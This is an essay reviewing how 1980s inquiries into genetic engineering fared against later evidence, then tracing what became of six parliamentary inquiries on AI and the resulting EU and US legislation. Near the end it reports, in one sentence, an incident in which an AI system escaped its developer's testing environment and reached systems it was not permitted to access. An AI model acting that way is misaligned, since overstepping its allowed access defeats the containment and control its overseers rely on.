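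The 1990 release directive contained a similar power. Where authorities had enough experience with an organism, the European Commission and a committee of national officials could allow a simplified procedure, in which one application could cover several trials. They could not exempt the organism from the procedure altogether. German authorities first approved releases under the simplified procedure in 1996, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zulässigkeit vereinfachter Verfahren bei der absichtlichen Freisetzung gentechnisch manipulierter Organismen* (1997). The company AgrEvo submitted three applications, for sugar beet, maize and winter rape, and a German seed breeder submitted one.

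That took new European legislation. The regulation came eight years after the 2018 ruling and will not apply until ten years after it. Leaving the EU allowed Britain to move faster, and in 2023 it passed a law on gene-edited plants and animals for England. Some EU law still applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, and Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) places the new regulation within the scope of that agreement.

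The need for new legislation was only one obstacle to revising the rules for crops. The contained-use directive also needed new legislation in 1998, but by then researchers had two decades of experience with laboratory microbes, and relaxing the rules did not put a new product in anyone's food. With crops, governments disagreed about safety, but also about farming, trade and consumer choice, which more safety data could not settle.

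The 2026 regulation will have the same problem. Its drafters left out animals, fungi and microorganisms because less is known about the safety of editing them. If that knowledge improves, the EU will have to pass another law to cover them.

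## Which recommendations were borne out and which were not

After 1990, legislators loosened the rules for laboratories and tightened those for crops, partly because they had learned more about both. Judged by what they learned, the inquiries of the 1980s were right that containment should match the danger of the organism, that authorities should examine releases one by one, and that people needed protection against the misuse of genetic tests. The German commission worried too much about small releases of engineered microbes and paid too little attention to weapons and the ownership of seeds.

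### A fair test

A recommendation can be sensible when it is made and still turn out to be unnecessary, just as insuring a house can be sensible even if it never burns down. So each recommendation needs two judgements: whether it made sense given what people knew at the time, and whether later events supported it.

The health ministry's paper on possible laws, which the Bundesregierung sent to parliament in January 1989, is a good guide to what people knew. The ministry thought it could judge the dangers of known disease germs fairly reliably, because vaccine makers had handled them for years. It saw no evidence that using these germs in genetic engineering created a new kind of risk. But it accepted that some risk remained that nobody could estimate, since good experience with one combination of host and carrier might not apply to another. It was much less sure about deliberate release,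 because few releases had taken place anywhere in the world and earlier introductions of foreign species were of limited use for comparison.

The absence of known harm from engineered organisms in Germany does not show that the Genetic Engineering Act worked, because the organisms may have been harmless all along. In its 2001 report on the Act, the German federal government said it knew of no harm to people or the environment in Germany from such organisms, and concluded that the law had proved effective as protection.

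Telling whether precautions prevented harm or were unnecessary requires finding places or periods in which people handled similar organisms with fewer precautions. If no harm appeared there either, the precautions were probably stricter than necessary. Where no such comparison exists, the question cannot be decided.

### Laboratories and factories

Biologists have worked with engineered K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, for half a century, in student courses and large industrial tanks, and nobody has traced an outbreak to it. Much of this work was done without the original strict precautions, because the NIH exempted many K-12 experiments in 1979 and more in the following years. The original containment rules for K-12 work were therefore stricter than necessary, though they were reasonable in 1976, when hardly anyone had tested whether the strain could spread.

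The record with dangerous germs is worse, but genetic engineering has rarely been the cause. In 1978, natural smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked upstairs. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the SARS virus, also natural, at work.

Some laboratory workers have caught engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and developed the same kind of sores that ordinary vaccinia causes. In 2010 a young French technician pricked her thumb while handling brain tissue from engineered mice that carried the agent of mad cow disease. She died in 2019 of the human form of the disease, which was caused by the infectious agent and not by the engineering of the mice.

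The largest open question is where the virus that caused COVID-19 came from. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the necessary information. Proof of an accident would still not show that anyone had engineered the virus.

These cases support the principle, dating back to Asilomar, that containment should match the danger of the organism. They also suggest that a law limited to engineered organisms covers the wrong group, since it includes harmless engineered bacteria and leaves out natural smallpox. The Enquete commission had recognized part of this problem and proposed a general law on biological safety, but the health ministry rejected the proposal.

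Belgium later did something similar, putting engineered organisms, natural germs and worker protection under one set of biosafety rules. The lawyer Matthias Herdegen, in an opinion printed with the German government's 2001 report, called the Belgian system the model for the European Union. He also pointed out that European law had begun to move in this direction. The 1998 revision of the contained-use directive provided for a list of engineered microbes that had proved safe and would be exempt from its main rules. By April 2001 the governments had agreed on the criteria, but the list did not exist yet.

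The commission's central demand, a binding law for every laboratory and factory, is harder to assess. The United States never passed one, and companies there followed the NIH Guidelines largely by choice. Neither Germany nor the United States has a known case of public harm from ordinary recombinant work. A statute gives inspectors powers that guidelines do not, but the safety records don't show that Germany needed one. The commission could not have known this in 1987, and with industrial production about to begin, it had good reason to ask for enforceable rules.

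### The five-year moratorium

The commission proposed its moratorium on releasing engineered microbes after ecologists had advised caution. According to the Bundestag, experts at the research committee's public hearing on releases in March 1988 already disagreed about the moratorium, though they accepted the commission's other recommendations on the subject in principle.

Parliament rejected the moratorium in 1989, so we can't observe its effects. It would have prevented very little in Germany, though, because researchers there did not release an engineered microbe in a field until the mid-1990s. That microbe was a root bacterium with a firefly gene that made it easy to track.

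Other countries did release microbes during the five years. The Californian ice-minus trials of 1987 caused no known damage. That October, Belgian researchers began putting out baits with a new rabies vaccine for foxes, a live vaccinia virus carrying one rabies gene. Wildlife officials in Europe and North America later spread many millions of doses, and the vaccine helped eliminate fox rabies from Belgium and France.

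The vaccine virus has also infected people. In 2000 a pregnant woman in Ohio tried to take a bait from her dog, which bit her, and the virus got into the wound. She recovered and had a healthy baby. Doctors reported a second case in Pennsylvania in 2009. The harm from two infections is small compared with the benefit of controlling rabies, but they show that a released virus can reach people.

A German moratorium might not have covered this vaccine, since the research committee listed viruses separately from microorganisms. Germany eliminated fox rabies anyway, with vaccines made from weakened rabies virus.

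Later evidence did not support the commission's cautious recommendation of a moratorium. That evidence is limited, because most of the early trials were small and the organisms survived poorly. But the moratorium would have lasted only five years, and nearly all the trials in that time would have been small.

A pause also has value only if people learn something during it. Researchers could study how engineered bacteria survived in sealed soil samples and greenhouses, but eventually they had to test them outdoors. The ministry's 1989 paper was more practical, proposing that organisms be tested one at a time under controlled conditions to find rules that would apply to later cases.

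### Examining releases one by one

The Cologne petunias showed why individual tests were useful. In the summer of 1990 the Max Planck researchers planted about 30,000 of them and waited for the rare speckled flowers that would reveal a jumping gene. They found far more pale and patchy flowers than jumping genes could explain. Many plants had chemically switched off the added maize gene, and this became more common as the season went on. The change was harmless, but it surprised the researchers and supported the view that a gene's effect can depend on its surroundings.

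Examining crops individually also caught a real danger. In the early 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them better animal feed. In blood tests of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts, eight had antibodies that reacted to the added protein. The company abandoned the soybean before it went on sale. An ordinary cross could not have moved a nut allergen into a soybean, but most other engineered soybeans carry no such risk. A single rule for all engineered crops that was lenient enough for those soybeans would have been too lax for this one.

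Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (2001), the German Research Foundation's statement on food, also recommended assessing each case separately. It called for research into the ecological effects of how farmers grew a plant, as well as those of the plant itself. The foundation was not neutral, since it had attacked the proposed moratorium in 1987. Its president in 2001, Winnacker, was a former member of the Enquete commission.

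The review procedures had drawbacks. *Grüne Gentechnik* (2006), a report by the German Bundestag's technology assessment office, lists about 10,000 applications for field releases in the United States between 1988 and 2003 and about 1,850 in the European Union. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one European application can cover up to ten years and nobody recorded which trials took place. But European applications fell clearly after 1996 and 1997, and major European companies increasingly held their trials in the United States, much as the Danish Conservatives had predicted in 1989.

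Rules that vary with the case also need someone to enforce them. In 2003, seed and pollen from a lawn grass engineered to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate escaped from test fields in Oregon. The Department of Agriculture fined the company that ran the tests $500,000 in 2007 but could not recall the grass, which was still growing wild in the region years after it escaped.

### What engineered crops did and did not do

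The ministry's 1989 paper listed the benefits Germany could hope to gain from genetic engineering. The ministry expected the most from medicine, but it also expected new foods, more reliable harvests, cleaner production and microbes that dispose of waste. The medical forecast was right. Engineered cells now make nearly all the world's insulin, as well as many vaccines and cancer drugs. Waste-eating microbes never became an important product.

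Two traits came to dominate engineered crops. Some crops make a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that kills certain insects, and others survive weedkillers. By 1999, farmers grew engineered crops on almost 40 million hectares, about half of them in the United States, according to the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft. The area has since grown to about 200 million hectares.

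Crops altered to improve the product for consumers did much worse. In 2006 the technology assessment office counted 11 such crops that at least one country had approved. They were five slow-ripening tomatoes, three carnations, a low-nicotine tobacco, and a rapeseed and a soybean with altered oils. The rapeseed and soybean had failed in the American market. The forecasters had predicted many useful plants, but seed companies mainly developed traits that farmers would pay for.

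By 2001 millions of people had eaten genetically engineered food, and the German Research Foundation knew of no reported illness that the engineering had caused. This is weak evidence of safety, because most of those people did not know they were eating it and no doctor was looking for an effect.

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) had better evidence. A committee of 20 experts reviewed more than 900 publications, heard 80 speakers and read over 700 public comments. They examined animal feeding experiments, though many of the experiments were small. They also compared long-term disease records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered food since the mid-1990s, with those from Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. They found no differences between the two regions' trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac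 disease or food allergies that matched the introduction of the crops.

The fair test requires this kind of comparison, with Europe as the cautious group. The comparison could miss a small or slow effect, but a large one would probably have shown up. The committee found no substantiated evidence that food from the approved crops was less safe than other food.

Ecologists had warned in the 1980s that engineered plants might spread like foreign weeds, or pass their genes to wild relatives. Michael Crawley and colleagues tested in Britain whether the plants would spread. They sowed engineered and ordinary rapeseed, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 natural habitats and followed them for ten years. The engineered plants never survived better than the ordinary ones, and nearly all the populations died out within four years. But these plants had been engineered to tolerate weedkillers or kill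 insects. A gene for drought resistance might help a plant much more in the wild.

The ecologists were right that engineered genes would spread, but the ecological damage they feared has not appeared. Engineered rapeseed grows along roads in North Dakota, and some of these plants tolerate two weedkillers, a combination that no company had sold. The 2016 committee accepted that gene flow had happened but found no case in which it had harmed a wild plant population.

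**Weeds and weedkillers.** The Danish Social Democrats made the best forecast with their 1989 warning about farmers' dependence on weedkillers. In Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, which began in 1999, researchers tested a related question by splitting each of about 200 fields and planting one half with a weedkiller-tolerant crop and the other with an ordinary one. Weeds, their seeds and some of the insects that live on them were scarcer in the tolerant beet and rapeseed. The spraying caused the differences, not the added gene, and in maize the result was reversed because farmers normally treated ordinary maize with an even harsher weedkiller.

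On many American farms, glyphosate replaced a mixture of other weed-control methods, and weeds that happened to tolerate it multiplied. In 2005 scientists confirmed that Palmer amaranth in Georgia had become resistant. This weed can grow taller than a person and ruin a cotton crop. Weed scientists have since found glyphosate resistance in more than 50 species around the world. Some of this resistance developed without engineered crops, but those crops made heavy use of a single weedkiller much easier. The 2016 committee called resistant weeds a major problem for farming.

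Insect-resistant crops did better. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies of engineered soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, farmers who grew these crops used 37 per cent less pesticide, harvested 22 per cent more and earned 68 per cent more profit. Most of the reduction in pesticide came from the insect-resistant crops. The National Academies' committee found no sign that engineering had made average American yields grow faster. Both results may be correct, since the largest gains in the 147 studies were in poorer countries, where farmers had previously had less protection against insects.

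Weizsäcker, the biologist who addressed the Enquete commission, expected farmed landscapes to lose genetic variety. The range of crops in the American Midwest has narrowed since the 1980s. The 2016 committee found no study that had tested whether engineered crops were the cause, and farm subsidies and demand for maize ethanol are plausible alternatives. His warning is still hard to test forty years later.

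The commission raised no objection to genetic methods in livestock, ignoring a correct warning from its own staff about animal health. In 1989 researchers at the US Department of Agriculture reported on pigs with an added growth hormone gene. The pigs were leaner and used their feed more efficiently, but many had stomach ulcers, arthritis, and heart or kidney disease. Later projects have done less harm to the animals, and in 2025 the FDA approved pigs edited to resist a serious lung disease. The commission was right not to reject all such methods, but it should have objected to some of them.

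### Liability without a victim

In 1989 the ministry suggested liability without fault and compulsory insurance. It expected stricter liability to make operators more careful and to help victims. Parliament put both measures into the 1990 Act, but the insurance requirement needed an ordinance to take effect, and the government did not issue one for many years.

By 2001 the German government still had no reports of claims under these rules. Strict liability may have made operators careful, or there may have been nothing to claim for. American firms had a similarly good laboratory record without a special liability law, which suggests that the German rule made little difference to laboratory safety.

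The large compensation claims were for lost sales, not injuries. In 2006 American officials found traces of Bayer's unapproved engineered rice in the commercial harvest. The rice came from field trials that had ended five years earlier. Nobody fell ill, but Europe and Japan restricted imports and the price fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

A German law passed in 2004 lets farmers claim compensation if a neighbour's engineered crop prevents them from selling a harvest as organic or unmodified. If several neighbours could have caused the contamination, each can be liable for the whole loss. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2010. By then German farmers grew almost no engineered crops, so the rule has had little effect, except perhaps to deter farmers from planting them.

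### The long road to genetic testing laws

The Enquete commission's proposed germline ban became law within four years, but the protection it called for against the misuse of genetic tests by employers and insurers took 22 years to become law.

A test can reveal a disease long before it begins. The concern was that an employer might then reject a healthy applicant who is likely to fall ill at 50, or that an insurer might refuse her a policy. In 1987 doctors could test for few such diseases, so the concern was mostly about future tests.

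The subject then passed from one body to another. The ministry left the use of genetic engineering on people out of its 1989 paper and referred to a new working group of the federal and state governments under the justice ministry. According to Justizministerium Rheinland-Pfalz (1989), that state's bioethics commission used the Enquete report as the basis for its own study of tests on employees, in court cases and in insurance. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Genomanalyse* (1994) described legal rules for tests on people as increasingly urgent, but no law followed.

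In May 2002 another Enquete commission, on law and ethics in modern medicine, recommended comprehensive legislation. DRZE's *Political initiatives for legislation on genetic diagnostics*, an overview by a German bioethics centre, reports that the commission based this on people's right to control information about themselves. The commission and the federal and state data protection officers wanted an explicit ban on predictive tests without the patient's consent. In 2001 the insurers had tried to make a law unnecessary by promising not to demand tests.

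A case in Hesse then showed that the danger was real. In 2003 the authorities refused to make a young teacher a civil servant because her father had Huntington's disease. Each child of a patient has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting this incurable brain disorder. The teacher was healthy and did not want to be tested. A court in Darmstadt ruled in her favour in 2004.

The Bundestag passed the Genetic Diagnostics Act in April 2009, and most of it took effect in February 2010. Employers may not ask for genetic tests or use their results, with narrow exceptions for safety at work. Insurers may not demand tests either, but they may ask about existing results for life and disability policies worth more than 300,000 euros. Müller-Röber, Boysen and colleagues (2009) note in *Zweiter Gentechnologiebericht* that the Act emphasised genetic counselling and regulated matters the medical profession had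 previously handled itself. They also report that the number of known genes behind single-gene diseases had more than doubled since 2000, which helps to explain why parliament finally acted.

The United States took almost as long. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced her first bill against genetic discrimination in 1995. In 2001 a federal agency sued the railway company BNSF, which had secretly tested the blood of workers with wrist injuries for a genetic trait. The company paid $2.2 million to settle. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, with one vote against it across both chambers. The Act covers health insurance and employers with at least 15 workers, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

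Workers have filed only a few hundred complaints of genetic discrimination a year, compared with tens of thousands about other kinds of discrimination at work. The laws may have deterred employers, or employers may never have had much interest in genes. The railway and teacher cases both predate the laws, so they are better evidence that people needed protection, though they do not show how many did.

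The commission deserves credit for foresight here, but little for the 2009 Act, which followed another inquiry, a court case and major advances in testing. The delay may also have helped, since a law passed in 1990 would have had to define tests that had not yet been invented.

### Weapons and seeds

The commission was right that international control of biological weapons was weak. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans such weapons but has no inspectors, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

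The commission missed how much genetic engineering mattered. While it was meeting, the Soviet Union was running a huge secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty, and its scientists were using the new techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The programme's institutes posed as civilian drug research, which they could do because the line between peaceful and military work was blurred. Western governments learned the details only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The commission could not have known about the programme, but Gill found in its papers a warning from the German defence ministry about that blurred line.

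Peaceful research raised the same problem. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile added a mouse immune gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant and some that had been vaccinated. Publishing the work showed others how to do the same.

The Asilomar conference had left the same gap as the German commission by setting misuse aside. According to the National Academies, American policy on misuse developed mostly in reaction to events, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Those letters contained a natural strain, and there has been no confirmed attack with an engineered germ. But deliberate misuse has become one of the main concerns about the technology, and the inquiries of the 1980s gave governments little advice on it.

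The commission also wrote little about who would own the new seeds, although the Greens objected to patents on living things in their dissent. By 2001 private companies funded about 80 per cent of agricultural biotechnology research, and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft observed that the seed market was becoming concentrated. The largest mergers came later. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 for about $63 billion, and the American companies Dow and DuPont combined their seed businesses into Corteva. Around 2020, Bayer and Corteva together supplied about 70 per cent of American maize seed and two thirds of soybean seed.

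Patents gave these companies unusual power over farmers. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an Indiana farmer had infringed Monsanto's patent by planting the offspring of its engineered soybeans without permission.

Genetic engineering was not the only cause of the concentration. Large companies already dominated hybrid maize, for which farmers have to buy new seed every year. The cost of safety reviews probably contributed too, because a small breeder can rarely afford years of tests for one trait. The commission's advice to examine every release may therefore have strengthened the large companies, whose power the commission hardly discussed. Its members would have found this difficult to foresee in detail, but the general question of ownership was already before them.

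### The verdicts

The verdicts in the table are based only on later evidence, and some advice that it did not support was still reasonable when the inquiries gave it. Where the German commission neglected a subject, "not borne out" means that the neglect turned out to be a mistake.

| Recommendation or forecast | Legal outcome | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match containment to the danger of the organism | NIH Guidelines, 1976; German Act and European directive, 1990 | Dangerous natural germs have escaped; K-12 has caused no known outbreak, even under looser rules | Borne out |
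| A binding safety law for all laboratories and factories | German Act, 1990 | No known public harm from ordinary recombinant work in Germany, or in the United States without such a law | Undecidable |
| Five-year halt to releases of engineered microbes | Rejected by the Bundestag, 1989 | Early trials abroad caused no known environmental damage | Not borne out |
| Examine each release separately | German Act and European directive, 1990; American agency reviews | Risks differed greatly between genes, plants and places | Borne out |
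| Danish warning that tolerant crops would keep farmers dependent on weedkillers | No general ban; such edited plants excluded from Europe's lighter rules, 2026 | Heavy use of glyphosate; more than 50 resistant weed species | Borne out |
| Weizsäcker's warning about lost diversity | None | Fewer kinds of crops in parts of the United States, cause unknown | Undecidable |
| No objection to genetic methods in livestock | No ban | Severe illness in growth-hormone pigs; better results with disease resistance | Not borne out |
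| Liability without fault, with compulsory cover | German Act, 1990; insurance duty long without effect | No reported claims by 2001; the largest American losses were lost sales | Undecidable |
| Criminal ban on germline modification | Embryo Protection Act, 1990 | Uneven edits in the children born in China in 2018 | Borne out |
| Protection against misuse of genetic tests | American Act, 2008; German Act, 2009 | Proven cases before the laws, but few complaints since | Borne out |
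| Little attention to biological weapons | Weapons bans mentioned in the German Act, 1993 | Secret Soviet programme; dangerous results from peaceful research | Not borne out |
| Little attention to control of seeds | No specific measure | Two companies supply most American maize and soybean seed | Not borne out |

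## What has become of early parliamentary inquiries into AI

The earliest of the six parliamentary inquiries in the table began in 2017, when no major country had a general law on artificial intelligence. By December 2026, the six had had two to eight years to show results. The European Union has passed a broad statute, the AI Act, which it drafted without waiting for any of these inquiries. Britain and the United States still have no comparable law. As with genetic engineering, some recommendations ended up in guidelines, and others became law for reasons largely unrelated to the inquiries.

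| Inquiry | Who sat | Dates | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords select committee | 13 peers | 2017 to 2018 | Economic, ethical and social effects of AI |
| Enquete commission of the Bundestag | 19 deputies and 19 outside experts | 2018 to 2020 | Effects on society, the economy and the environment |
| European Parliament special committee | 33 members | 2020 to 2022 | AI's effects on the EU, and a plan for the future |
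| House of Commons science committee | 11 members | 2022 to 2024 | How Britain should govern AI |
| US Senate working group | 4 senators | 2023 to 2024 | Where Senate committees should legislate |
| US House task force | 24 representatives | 2024 | American leadership in AI, and possible safeguards |

### The German commission is overtaken

The Bundestag set up a commission on AI thirty-four years after appointing its commission on genetic engineering. The outside experts came from universities, trade unions and companies such as SAP and Infineon. In a statement for the Social Democrats, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, Röspel (2020) described two years of debate, analysis and occasional quarrels. The commission's report was about 800 pages long.

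The commission worked more openly than in the 1980s. According to the official summary from the German Bundestag (2020), it put its experts' presentations online, ran a discussion platform for citizens and streamed its findings. It said it was "neither possible nor would it make sense to halt this change", so it proposed nothing like the earlier five-year moratorium. Its members also agreed less. The CDU/CSU, the larger governing party, dissented from the summary's chapters on data and on society, and the Left dissented from the chapter on business and work.

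One recommendation seems to have become law within eight months. The commission wanted to update the rights of works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's employees, so that they could influence how employers use AI. In June 2021 a new law made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert on AI and required employers to tell them about planned uses. But the government had already promised in its AI strategy of November 2018 to protect these rights, when the commission had barely started. The law also did less than the commission wanted, since it gave works councils no new say over how AI changes the amount of work.

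The commission also asked for legal limits on the personal data that advertisers and platforms use to aim political messages at individuals. An EU regulation that has applied since October 2025 requires explicit consent for this use and forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion. European legislators had been worried about the practice since 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected Facebook users' data for political campaigns. They would probably have passed the regulation without the German commission's report.

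The commission advised extending existing rules sector by sector and leaving enforcement mainly to the authorities that knew each sector. Its members disagreed about whether to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance. The AI Act does sort them, though it lets existing authorities supervise many products. The commission saw no urgent need for new liability rules, but in 2024 the EU extended strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to apply the change. The commission's call for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons has not led to a treaty.

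Some deputies had worried that others would act before the inquiry commission finished. In a March 2020 question (German Bundestag, 2020), they asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations as they emerged instead of waiting for the final report. By then the European Commission had published its White Paper on AI, which proposed stricter rules for high-risk uses.

### Britain: a code, no regulator and no bill

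The House of Lords asked its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". The committee's *AI in the UK* (2018) lists the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford among its members. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018) records a debate in which the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, praised the members' high degree of unanimity after nine months of work.

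The committee's best-known proposal was a code for all sectors, which Legal IT Insider's *AI in the UK* reported on the day of publication. The code was based on five ethical principles. In March 2023 the government gave regulators five principles of its own, without statutory force. These resemble the committee's recommendation turned into guidelines, though the government said it had built on principles the OECD agreed in 2019. The two British lists overlap on fairness and on making AI systems understandable. The government left out the Lords' principle that citizens should have a right to education about AI, and their demand that no AI system should have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

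The Lords committee also saw no need for a separate AI regulator, according to Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a law firm's summary. Britain has not created one, but the government had shown no wish to anyway. The committee wanted Britain to replace its unusually narrow definition of autonomous weapons with one closer to those of other countries, but the government answered that it had no plans to do so.

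In December 2020 another Lords committee checked what had become of the 2018 report. It concluded that the government had to move from deciding what the ethics of AI were to building them into systems (UK Parliament, *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report*, 2020). Such follow-up is useful, but it shows that after more than two years the government had produced principles but put little into practice.

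In August 2023 the Commons science committee recommended a narrowly focused AI bill in the next legislative programme, but the government did not include one. The committee's final report appeared in May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for an election. In it, the committee called the £10 million set aside to prepare regulators for AI clearly insufficient and advised the next government to be ready to legislate. It also wanted the government to name any developer that refused to let the AI Safety Institute, a state testing body, examine its models before release.

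The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The committee's recommendation therefore had little effect, even though the new government seemed to favour it.

### The European Parliament's committee and the AI Act

The European Parliament's special committee could make recommendations but could not amend legislation. Parliament adopted the committee's report in May 2022, but the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission presented the proposal as a further step in the strategy set out in its White Paper, so the committee cannot have prompted it.

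The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including software that selects job applicants or assesses who can repay a loan, must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and allow human oversight. Other systems are subject to lighter duties or none. For most systems, the rules depend on how the system is used, much as they do in product-based regulation of biotechnology.

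The special committee supported this approach, but the Commission had already chosen it, so a better test of the committee's influence is a proposal that was not in the draft. The committee wanted operators of high-risk systems to be strictly liable for harm and to carry insurance, which Parliament had first requested in 2020 and which resembled the rule in Germany's Genetic Engineering Act. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a weaker directive that would have helped victims prove that a company was at fault, and it withdrew that proposal in 2025.

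The committee also called for much wider public education about AI. Parliament later added to the Act a duty for companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, which the Commission's draft had not included. The committee may have contributed to this, because its chairman, Dragoș Tudorache, became one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act. His role was much like that of the three Enquete members who helped revise the German bill in 1990. But nobody can tell from the texts whether Parliament would have added the duty without the inquiry.

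Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The German commission had insisted that humans continue to decide personnel matters. The Act's requirement for human oversight of recruitment software will now apply more than seven years after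 the commission's report, unless legislators postpone it again.

### Two American reports in one year

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI for senators. He and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that technology executives had extraordinary access to the senators while the public and the press could not observe the discussions. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the plan in 2023, before the forums began.

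The roadmap's most specific request was for federal spending on AI research outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year. The next budget, for 2025, mostly continued existing spending levels. Hickok and Rotenberg recount that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data also failed. They think the closed meetings contributed, because the public never understood the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. His explanation seems more likely, since other congressional committees held many public hearings on AI in those years and Congress still passed no broad AI law.

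The House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats reported in December 2024. It consulted more than 100 experts, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), and made 89 recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*.

Both groups wanted Congress to address harmful deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced the bill a month after the roadmap and six months before the House report. Teenage victims had campaigned for it, and Melania Trump's support helped it pass. It almost certainly did not depend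 on the roadmap or the House report.

The task force was more cautious about state laws on AI and recommended studying existing rules before Congress decided whether to override them. Seven months later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, but the issue returned in 2026.

In April 2026 the task force's two leaders, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, put more than 20 proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act. The bill relies largely on voluntary standards, research and training, but it would also raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. "It is not designed to be controversial," Lieu said in an interview reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The House referred the bill to seven committees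 on the day Lieu introduced it, and LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows no further action. Some parts of it have advanced as separate bills. In June a House committee voted 29 to 0 to approve one of them, the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data.

### Chatbots and agents

The inquiries differed in how well they foresaw general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work without separate training for each. The Lords concentrated on systems built for particular tasks, which was reasonable in 2018. The German commission had less excuse, because OpenAI had described GPT-3, a single model that could translate, answer questions and write essays, five months before the commission reported. The official summary calls AI systems "ultimately just a tool" and does not mention general-purpose models. Its examples are voice commands,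 spam filters, robot vacuum cleaners and programs that play Go.

Few German companies had much experience to offer. Only 6 per cent used AI in 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), a summary from the group that studied work and education. The commission wanted research on how often officials contradict an AI system's recommendations, because human oversight is worth little if they nearly always accept them. This question has since become more important.

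The first draft of the AI Act had the same gap, because its duties depended on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. Governments began to discuss the problem in late 2021. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models. The final Act has a separate chapter on these models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, such as testing and reporting serious incidents. The special committee had finished its work six months before ChatGPT appeared, and its report centred on fields such as health, jobs and climate policy.

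The British and American inquiries of 2023 and 2024 could hardly overlook general-purpose models. The Commons committee listed 12 challenges for governing AI, including bias and threats to human existence. One of Schumer's forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and the roadmap asked Senate committees to better define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

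None of the six inquiries gave much attention to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The House report had separate chapters on agriculture and small business but none on agents. The AI Act has no separate rules for them either, although its general duties can apply to the models they run on.

### The bills before Congress

Legislators soon had to pay attention to AI agents. In July 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an incident that same week in which an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits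 and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Work on such a bill had begun before the incident. Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it followed a new safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. Pressure from the states therefore explains the timing better than the task force's report does. The task force still had some influence through two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, since Obernolte had led the task force and Scott Franklin had belonged to it.

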